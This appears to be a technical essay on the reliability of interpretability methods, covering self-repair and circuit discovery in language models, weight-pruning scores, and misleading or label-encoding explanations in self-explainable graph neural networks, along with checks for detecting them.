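When researchers knock out one component of a language model, other components often compensate for part of the lost effect, a phenomenon called self-repair. As Chen and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 in 2022. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, some attention heads copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers knocked those heads out, backup heads that had been largely inactive took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same pattern for whole attention layers during factual recall. It also raises the question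 of which layer is responsible for the output, the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates when that layer is knocked out.

Self-repair is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, an open language model, by comparing what a head adds directly to the model's output with how far the output falls when the head is knocked out. If a head adds 1.0 and the output falls by only 0.3, other components have made up 0.7. Other components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but knocking out these heads still had a small, noticeable effect.

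These studies left open whether the backups switch on after a loss or were at work all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for the second. The researchers had four open models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned down these neurons' signal gradually, on a scale λ, instead of deleting them. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model has read.

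At each setting, they measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. The contribution followed roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal model, where it opposes the right verdict, and +1 once the core's signal is gone. Its importance changes sign between rounds even though the component follows the same rule.

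If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three settings and used them to predict the contributions at two settings in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though they acknowledge it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence comes from two narrow tasks, so it doesn't settle how self-repair works in general.

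Two ways of knocking out a neuron can give different results because they put it at different points on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Replacing its value with the average, 2, puts it at λ = 0. Setting it to zero puts it at λ = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. A counterweight can therefore get quite different scores in two rounds, even though both are described as removing the same core neuron.

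### When the order of removal decides

ACDC changes the network while measuring it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the procedure. The user sets a threshold, and the algorithm works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces what flows along a connection and measures the effect on the output. If the effect is below the threshold, it prunes that connection and tests the next one in the remaining network.

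If edges A and B are substitutes, testing either one first removes it and keeps the other. The two possible circuits work equally well, but each makes a different edge look important. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which ACDC visits nodes significantly affects how well it identifies circuits.

Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the attention heads within each layer, which is arbitrary, and measured how much the circuits changed at a fixed threshold. The IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 appeared in at least one. When they set removed edges to zero instead of using activations from another prompt, the average rose to 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every circuit.

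A frequency filter applied across such circuits could discard two edges that substitute for each other, as it could with resampled data. EAP doesn't depend on the order in which edges are tested, because it scores every edge in the intact network, but it can then give both substitutes a low score and drop them both.

### What weight pruning learned about rescoring

A similar problem arises when people shrink a network by pruning individual weights, the numbers it learns. *PLATON* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two methods. One-shot pruning scores the weights of a fully trained model, removes the low-scoring ones and retrains the rest. Iterative pruning removes weights during training and recomputes the scores as it goes, so the selection can follow the model as it changes. According to the paper, iterative pruning does significantly better when few weights remain. Senthil Kumar's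 circuit condensation also rescores after every cut.

Rescoring brings its own trouble, because each new score comes from a small batch of data and the model is still learning. Some weights alternate between pruned and active, which can make training unstable. PLATON therefore tracks both the importance of each weight and how much that importance varies. At training step $t$, the importance of weight $\theta_j$ is an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero:

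$$I_j^{(t)} = \left|\theta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\right|$$

The method smooths this value over time, measures how far the latest value lies from the smoothed one, and smooths that distance as well:

$$\bar I_j^{(t)} = \beta_1 \bar I_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta_1)\, I_j^{(t)}$$

$$U_j^{(t)} = \big|I_j^{(t)} - \bar I_j^{(t)}\big|, \qquad \bar U_j^{(t)} = \beta_2 \bar U_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta_2)\, U_j^{(t)}$$

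The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly the averages move. (They have nothing to do with the conciseness penalty β.) The final score is the product

$$S_j^{(t)} = \bar I_j^{(t)}\,\bar U_j^{(t)}$$

and PLATON keeps the weights with the highest scores. A pruned weight becomes zero but can return later if its score rises.

Suppose one weight has a smoothed importance of 0.20 and a variation of 0.01, and another has 0.10 and 0.05. PLATON scores them 0.002 and 0.005, ranking the second higher because its importance is less certain, even though its smoothed importance is half as large. Self-Denoising would give that weight a lower score. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the PLATON score on BERT-base, a language model from 2018, keeping 10% of its weights. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 (judging sentiment) and RTE (judging whether one sentence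 follows from another), and a correlation measure on CoLA (judging grammar), all multiplied by 100.

| Score | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance × variation (PLATON) | 90.5 | 65.3 | 44.3 |
| Importance alone | 89.4 | 63.6 | 42.8 |
| Variation alone | 89.3 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| Importance ÷ variation | 80.9 | 56.7 | Training failed |

Dividing importance by its variation, which penalises unstable weights, does far worse than anything else. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that pruning should spare uncertain weights. But the variation isn't scaled by importance, so a weight with ten times the importance will tend to have about ten times the variation, and dividing cancels most of the information about importance. The variation alone works nearly as well as the importance alone, which suggests that the two largely measure the same thing. The gain from multiplying them, between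 1.1 and 1.7 points, is better evidence for protecting unstable weights, but it is much smaller than the loss from dividing.

It makes sense to treat instability in opposite ways because the mistakes have different consequences. If PLATON wrongly keeps a weight, it can prune that weight a few steps later, but wrongly removing one can disrupt training. An explanation of a finished model has no later steps to correct a mistake, and a spurious edge on a short list can mislead the reader. PLATON is also meant to produce an accurate small model, which doesn't have to show how the large one worked.

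### Different edges, same computation

Scores can also change because a different component has taken over the same role. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names for IOI after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and lost this behaviour late in training just as a third head took it up. The models' performance stayed steady through these changes.

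To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model solves IOI. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and the name-copying heads then output the other name. The researchers then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. After the circuit had formed, the scores did not shift dramatically and generally stayed above 50%. The algorithm therefore seems to stay the same even when the heads that carry it out change. However, the researchers looked only for the algorithm they had found at the end of training, and a score of 50% or 70% does not rule out a second one operating alongside it. They also caution that the result may not extend to harder tasks or other model families.

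Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the model fixed and changed only the words in the prompt. In their main task, which is plain copying, the model reads five words followed by a target word and ten distractors, then sees the same five words again and must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixes all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on fresh samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

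Judged by circuit edges alone, the models appear to process rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than circuits from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words are also bigger.

The researchers then tested whether the edges that ACDC had found in only one band were specialised for that band. They added those edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Specialised edges should help mostly on their own band.

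| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The edges help almost as much on the other bands as on their own, while the same number of random edges adds less than 0.03. In every model except the smallest, the edges that ACDC found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy. Even within one band, only 21–27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4b recur in all three runs, yet circuits perform as well on another run's test data as on their own.

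In a separate test that didn't use the circuits, the researchers copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, knocking out components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

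Most of the variation probably arises because ACDC has to choose among near-equivalent edges. When the researchers ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, the edges specific to one band mostly fell near or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while the shared edges ranked well inside it. A small change in the prompts could easily lead ACDC to select a different marginal edge.

The circuits aren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, where rarer words did not consistently produce larger circuits, the gap reversed in four of the five models. The small advantage in the table for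 circuits tested on their own band is also statistically reliable. It disappears when the researchers set removed edges to zero, but the larger models' circuits then have hardly any accuracy to compare, so the circuits may still be slightly specialised.

### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Two runs can find different circuits without either being wrong if more than one circuit can produce the behaviour. In other work from 2025, summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues tested this by training small networks on logical functions and checking every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, individual circuits had several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

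Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 by learning a mask over its edges, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Each circuit had to do the task with all other edges set to zero. On IOI they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both reach 100% accuracy but share only 96 edges. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Over 20 runs the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single underlying circuit.

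Their own figures also support a more cautious reading. The circuits share only 11 edges, but those edges alone reach over 90% accuracy. The two IOI circuits are also not substitutes in the sense used above, because removing the smaller one from the full model cuts accuracy to 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit's edges remain.

The 11 edges include the three from the earlier removal test, which reach 86.7% alone. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using those three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. It did find good circuits without them once the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. But in prompts with the same order as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name. A circuit could get these right by choosing the first name, which is easier than working out who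 is giving. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model can do the full IOI task without the three edges.

### What a defender of consistency can still ask for

A defender of consistency can accept all this and require stable scores only between rounds where the mechanism and the question stay the same. Scores would then have to be stable across new prompts of the same kind, but could change after edges are deleted, the model is trained further or a different type of corruption is used.

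It is harder to say whether importance should change under re-explanation. If the edges that fade are all unneeded, context-driven ones, as Tai and colleagues suppose, the second pass removes nothing the model relied on. An unchanged prediction isn't enough to confirm this. If edges A and B are substitutes and the explanation keeps only A, the prediction stays the same, but A's removal score rises from 0 to 1. One would have to know about B to notice the change, and testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small for such relations would take about 528 million removals.

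The restriction also doesn't make lists of edges reliable to compare, because ACDC can switch between substitutes on fresh prompts even though the model is the same. It may be better to require that the circuits agree in function, and to test this by running each circuit on the other's data and swapping internal states, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. The test needs a strict definition of the circuit, because many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including those the algorithm rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, this raises the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

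Finding that two circuits are functionally equivalent doesn't tell an auditor who wants to disable a behaviour which edges to cut. The auditor also needs to know that A and B are substitutes, because cutting A alone would achieve nothing. Circuits with the same edges may also function differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same attention head keeps its role in IOI but carries different internal signals for different sentence templates.

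## Stable explanations that are wrong

An attribution score can be correct or wrong whether or not it changes between rounds. Self-consistency training is vulnerable to stable but wrong scores because its loss depends only on whether two masks agree. A model can lower that loss by relying on better evidence or by producing masks that agree regardless of the evidence.

### Masks that repeat themselves

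The simplest way for an explainer to produce the same mask each time is to ignore its input. If its last layer has weights of zero and a bias of 2, every edge gets a score of σ(2), about 0.88, on the original graph and on any weighted version of it. The self-consistency loss is then zero, as it would be for any other constant score.

A mask of ones leaves the graph unchanged, so the explainer's second pass produces the same mask even if the explainer uses its input. This mask also keeps all the evidence the classifier might need, whereas a mask of zeros deletes every edge.

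GAT's collapse on MUTAGENICITY, described earlier, is an example. The table compares GAT with CAL, which Tai and colleagues trained either with the self-consistency loss alone or with an added conciseness penalty. The figures are percentages averaged over ten models.

| Model | AUC | FID− | Average edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, original | 91.71 | 0.37 | 88.66 |
| GAT, self-consistency loss alone | 81.79 | 0.00 | 99.99 |
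| CAL, original | 96.39 | 2.06 | 73.09 |
| CAL, self-consistency loss alone | 96.52 | 0.03 | 50.03 |
| CAL, self-consistency loss and penalty | 97.93 | 4.22 | 10.11 |

GAT's accuracy didn't suffer either, so only the AUC and the average score show the problem. The AUC understates it because it depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking a bond at 0.99999 above one at 0.9999 can still raise it. If the average score is 99.99%, at most about one bond in 100 can score below 0.99, so a chemist looking at the molecule would see nearly every bond highlighted.

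Comparing seeds wouldn't help either, because models that highlight everything produce matching explanations. According to a secondhand online summary of Tai and colleagues' work, the structural Hamming distance between these GAT models' explanations is only 0.04, compared with 12.65 for ordinary SMGNN on the same data.

The same training didn't cause a collapse on BENZENE, where it lowered GAT's average score from 64.16% to 50.94% and raised its AUC from 83.51 to 85.13. The MUTAGENICITY models probably collapsed because their scores started so close to 1, where the sigmoid is flat.

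CAL's result is odder because its average score was 50.03%, and the standard deviation across models fell from 14.58 to 0.10. Either half of the bonds score 1 and half score 0, or all of them score about 0.5. The second is more likely, since ten models would probably not all pick out exactly half of the bonds. If so, CAL's AUC also depends on how tiny differences in score order the bonds.

CAL's causal terms don't prevent a near-constant mask. CAL gives each edge the weight $m$ in one branch of the model and $1 - m$ in another, and training pushes the second branch towards uninformative predictions. At $m = 0.5$ both branches receive the same graph, but the second has its own classifier, which can make uninformative predictions by ignoring its input. Adding a conciseness penalty makes CAL much more selective and raises its AUC, but also makes its FID− over 100 times higher. Since lower FID−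 is better, that metric alone would strongly favour the near-constant mask.

Adding a penalty also appears to repair GAT, but those results duplicate SMGNN's, so only CAL provides independent evidence of the penalty's effect.

### What a penalty removes and what it lets in

SMGNN's penalty is β times the average edge score. In a molecule with 20 bonds, five of which are enough for the prediction, a mask of ones has a penalty of β. A mask with ones on those five bonds and zeros elsewhere has a penalty of β/4. Both masks can be identical across repeated explanations and support a correct prediction, so at the optimum any positive β gives the smaller mask a lower loss.

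GSAT's penalty does the same, but it is lowest when an edge's score equals the prior probability $r$. Such an edge adds nothing to the penalty, while an edge that scores 1 adds $-\ln r$, or 0.69 when $r$ is 0.5. Highlighting all 20 bonds therefore incurs four times the penalty of highlighting five and leaving the rest at $r$.

If the penalty is too strong, the model drops the needed edges too. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the bonds carry all the evidence. A model that scores every bond 0 can only guess, so its classification loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The five-bond explanation adds β/4 to the loss, so guessing gives a lower total loss once β exceeds about 2.8. Real models can lower their scores gradually and start to lose evidence well below that value, as SMGNN did on BA-2MOTIFS. The scores collapse towards 0 in SMGNN and towards $r$ in GSAT. In both cases the mask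 is constant again, so the self-consistency loss is zero.

A moderate penalty avoids both extremes, but it still favours the smallest explanation that allows a correct prediction, which may not be informative. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls what SI-GNNs extract "trivial explanations" because they only have to let the model reproduce its prediction. For example, if a model looks for a benzene ring in a molecule and finds none, any one of the molecule's bonds is enough to reproduce that prediction, because one bond contains no ring either.

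In the 20-bond molecule, highlighting one bond would incur a penalty of β/20, a fifth of the penalty for the five-bond explanation. One bond can still be enough for a correct prediction because the explainer processes the whole molecule before choosing what to highlight. It would be too little if the model received no other information.

### An explanation that encodes the label

The explainer can work out the label from the full graph and pass it to the classifier through the parts it chooses to highlight. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that a model that does this can reach the lowest possible expected loss.

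They illustrate this with a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. The scores here belong to nodes, though the argument also applies to edges. A model can then work as follows:

1. The explainer compares the numbers of red and blue nodes in the full graph.
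2. It highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier predicts 1 when it receives the violet node and 0 when it receives the green one.

The model always predicts the correct label, and its explanation is always a single node, one of two. Every graph contains both of these nodes, so neither has any bearing on the label. The red and blue nodes that determine the prediction never appear in the explanation.

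The theorem covers SMGNN, GSAT, CAL and two other designs, and assumes that the explainer gives each node either the highest or the lowest score. For SMGNN, the proof is that the classification loss is zero and one node is the smallest nonempty explanation, so no other model can have a lower penalty. A second theorem replaces the single nodes with larger patterns, which don't have to occur in every graph. If a pattern is no larger than the correct explanation, using it as a code achieves a loss at least as low. Both theorems prove that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them.

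Azzolin and colleagues then trained models to produce such explanations. They chose uninformative nodes for each class and added a loss that pushed those nodes' scores to 1 and all other scores to 0. The datasets were RBGV, the MUTAG molecules, handwritten digits converted to graphs, and sentences labelled by sentiment. The models had to highlight background pixels in the digits and punctuation in the sentences.

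It worked in 11 of the 12 combinations of three designs and four datasets, with an F1 score of at least 92% between the intended and actual explanations. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, at 59%. Accuracy hardly fell. GSAT's went from 94.7% to 93.8% on the digits, while SMGNN's rose from 89.9% to 95.3%, perhaps because a label code is easier to learn than a useful explanation.

Similar explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation, under ordinary training with settings that encouraged small explanations. SMGNN classified 98.9% of RBGV graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. On the digits it reached 86.8% accuracy, but it highlighted background pixels, and its AUC was 43.2, slightly worse than random scores would get. Explanations were better in other cases, where GSAT highlighted the digits themselves and SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the sentences.

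These results complement Tai and colleagues' finding that weak conciseness constraints fill explanations with redundant edges. Strengthening the penalty to remove those edges can favor a label code.

### Why faithfulness tests can miss the code

Azzolin and colleagues tested faithfulness measures on the deliberately manipulated models, whose explanations were known to be wrong. Allowing up to 50 changes to each graph, they computed a rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a measure flags as unfaithful. A good measure should flag nearly all of these explanations.

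Three of the existing measures alter the part of the graph outside the explanation and flag the explanation if the predicted class changes. FID− deletes that part, RFid− deletes random edges from it, and Suf replaces it with the corresponding part of another graph. The table gives the range of rejection ratios, in per cent, over the three designs.

| Dataset | FID− | RFid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
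| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

The RBGV example shows how a wrong explanation can go undetected. Deleting edges changes nothing, because the model only counts nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes then don't outnumber red ones, so the model highlights green again and repeats its prediction.

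The last column is the researchers' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$ and looks for the largest change in the prediction over all graphs between $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. For a graph with 12 red nodes and 8 blue ones, one choice of $G'$ keeps the green and violet nodes, all 8 blue nodes, and only 5 of the red ones. The prediction flips, even though $G'$ still contains the supposed explanation.

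There are far too many such graphs to try them all, so the researchers sample them. On RBGV, a larger budget raises EST's ratio from about 50% to about 65%, while the other measures either don't improve or level off near 17%. Suf does slightly better than EST on MUTAG, but EST is the only measure in the table that never falls close to zero.

EST can also reject a good explanation, because a partly deleted graph may be unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceptive explanation. For self-consistency, accepting a bad explanation is the more important error. If the explanation is the whole graph, the only graph between $R$ and $G$ is $G$ itself, so EST is always zero. GSAT highlighted entire sentences in the ordinary training runs, and EST rejected none of them. EST would also pass the collapsed GAT on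 MUTAGENICITY.

### Whether a label code passes re-explanation

The benchmark doesn't include re-explanation, but RBGV is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose unhighlighted nodes score 0. A graph with 12 red nodes and 8 blue ones gets the green node as its explanation. The second pass finds no red or blue nodes and highlights green again, so the masks match. A graph with 8 red nodes and 12 blue ones gets the violet node, but the second pass again finds no red or blue nodes and switches to green. Re-explanation therefore exposes the code for only one of the two classes.

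A small change to the explainer closes this gap. Let $n$ be the total weight of the nodes of a given colour, and let the explainer highlight violet whenever

$$n_{\text{blue}} - n_{\text{red}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n_{\text{violet}} - n_{\text{green}}) > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

and green otherwise. On an original graph, the violet and green nodes both have weight 1 and cancel out, so the rule still depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red. When only the violet node remains, the left side is ½ and the explainer highlights violet again. When only the green node remains, the left side is −½ and it highlights green again.

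This version repeats every explanation exactly and has a FID− of zero. It also has no classification loss and the smallest possible size penalty, so it minimises the combined loss used in self-consistency training. Such training could therefore turn an unreliable label code into a reliable one. The theorem by Cai and colleagues that optimal solutions are consistent across passes does not rule this out, because a label code can be optimal.

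GSAT doesn't need the modified rule. Its unhighlighted nodes score $r$ instead of 0, and Azzolin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 for their ordinary GSAT models on RBGV. In the second pass, 12 blue nodes have a total weight of 3.6 and 8 red nodes have 2.4. Blue still outweighs red, so an explainer that compares these totals highlights violet again. The blue and red nodes still contain the evidence, though the explanation marks them as unimportant.

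Testing whether small changes to the input alter the explanation wouldn't reliably show whether the explanation is wrong either. In RBGV, the explanation changes only when the comparison between red and blue changes, which also changes the label, so the code is very robust. Azzolin and colleagues also construct a fragile code, in which the explainer highlights the smallest available pattern that stands for the label. Adding one edge to a star-shaped pattern creates a triangle, which is smaller, so the explainer switches to it.

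Tai and colleagues report high AUCs on four benchmarks after self-consistency training. These scores make label codes unlikely on those benchmarks, since a code would match the marked edges only by accident. A high AUC is weaker evidence if the developer has a reason to mislead. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to highlight almost exactly what people had marked while also relying on attributes that the explanation left out.

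### Explanations that ignore the model

An older test reveals a different kind of false stability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and recomputed the scores. This destroys what the model has learned, so an explanation of the model should change a great deal.

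Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced similar maps even after the researchers randomized the model's upper layers, while plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the test. In a second test, the researchers trained models on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained models. They also noted that an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a classifier, can produce pictures much like some saliency maps. These pictures look convincing because objects have outlines, and they would be identical across training seeds because they don't depend on the classifier.

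For an SI-GNN, random weights would be most useful as a baseline. An untrained explainer often produces outputs close to zero before the sigmoid, so all its scores are close to 0.5 in both passes. The mean absolute difference between passes may therefore be very small even though the explainer has learned nothing. A trained model's self-consistency is more impressive if it clearly exceeds that of the same architecture before training.

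Randomization wouldn't detect the other failures in this section, though. Randomizing the explainer's learned weights would move the collapsed GAT's scores away from 1 and destroy an RBGV explainer's code. Both masks depend on the trained model, so both would pass the test.

### Checks to use alongside consistency

An SI-GNN's stable mask can be misleading in three ways, and no single check detects all of them. The table shows which checks would detect each one. Standard deviation can measure the spread of scores within a graph, and it is near zero for any near-constant mask.

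| Failure | Re-explanation | FID− | Spread of scores | EST | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every edge scores 1 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| The highlighted part encodes the label | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | Often | Usually |
| The explanation matches the marked edges but hides other evidence | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | In principle | No |

The minimum check therefore combines re-explanation with the spread of scores and EST, neither of which requires marked edges. Comparing models trained from different seeds can also help detect label codes. In RBGV, swapping the roles of green and violet gives an equally good model, so if training is equally likely to produce either version, half of all pairs of models will use opposite codes.

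A moderately redundant explanation could still pass EST. One with five needed bonds and five unneeded ones can have a wide spread of scores, repeat exactly, and pass because nothing essential is missing. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of necessity, which checks how much the prediction changes when parts of the explanation change. Unlike the earlier measure the paper compares it with, it falls as irrelevant items are added. It can't replace EST, though, because altering a label code also changes the prediction, which makes the code look necessary.

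## Why circuit scores vary between runs

In circuit research, many edges (connections inside the network) score high in one run and low in the next. A recurrence filter drops these edges, but whether that is right depends on why their scores changed, since an edge can matter even if its score is unstable. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a score is correct.

### Four sources of variation

The sample may contain too few prompts to estimate an edge's average score reliably. The prompts may also mix several types of input for which the model uses different edges. The analyst may have changed a setting, such as the type of corruption. EAP and its variants also estimate patching effects from gradients, with an error that differs from prompt to prompt.

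Suppose each run picks $m$ templates (sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns), splits $n$ prompts evenly among them and uses one combination of settings. If the four sources are independent, the variance of an edge's average score across runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \sigma_{\text{settings}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{template}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{gradient}}^2}{n}$$

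Each σ is the standard deviation due to one source, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ covers differences between prompts with the same template. Only the last term shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for settings, 0.3 for templates, 1 for prompts and 0.5 for gradient error, the variance with three templates and 100 prompts is 0.0525. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 reduces the variance by less than a quarter, to 0.0401.

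The formula is a simplification, since a new type of corruption can also change how much the prompts differ. It also leaves out gradient error that is the same in every run. If the gradient estimate inflates an edge's score on every prompt, the edge looks important each time and the error adds nothing to the variance.

Small samples and gradient errors can both produce spurious edges, which score highly even though the output doesn't depend on them. An edge that matters for only one template isn't spurious, however much its average score changes. Scores from different settings can both be right if they measure different effects, as when one run sets an activation to zero and another replaces it with an activation from another prompt. But some settings are worse for finding what the model uses.

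### New data and new settings

Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings separately. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks. They changed the data by bootstrapping, generating fresh datasets and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

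| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

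Over the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. This spread is wider than the gap between the overall averages of 56% and 80%.

Bootstrapping produces much lower overlap than fresh data, which is odd because a bootstrap resample should disturb an edge's average about as much as a new dataset of the same size. The datasets probably differed in size or content. For IOI, the researchers took a fixed dataset from Hanna and colleagues' work and a generator from an earlier paper. Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but only 15% in the fresh-data runs, and resampling alone is unlikely to cause a difference that large. The low bootstrap overlap is therefore weak evidence about sampling noise.

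GPT-2's perfect overlap on subject–verb agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the circuit has only one edge with the default settings. The selection procedure takes the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more until a path connects the input to the output, so a one-edge circuit must connect them directly. A direct connection is enough because each prompt is only "The" and a noun. The noun that determines the verb is the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry information forward from an earlier word.

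This procedure stops once a path exists, whether or not the circuit is faithful. In the tests of different settings on Llama-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 33 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of the IOI and agreement prompts. Larger, more faithful circuits might be more stable.

The Greater-Than circuits were better, and they show how much the settings matter. The researchers compared seven circuits with a median circuit, which was one of the seven, and the table lists five of the seven. "Combining" is how the procedure merges the separate scores that make up an edge's importance, and "replacement" is what it substitutes for the original activation.

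| Estimator | Combining | Replacement | Edges | Overlap with median circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average activation | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average for each position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 |

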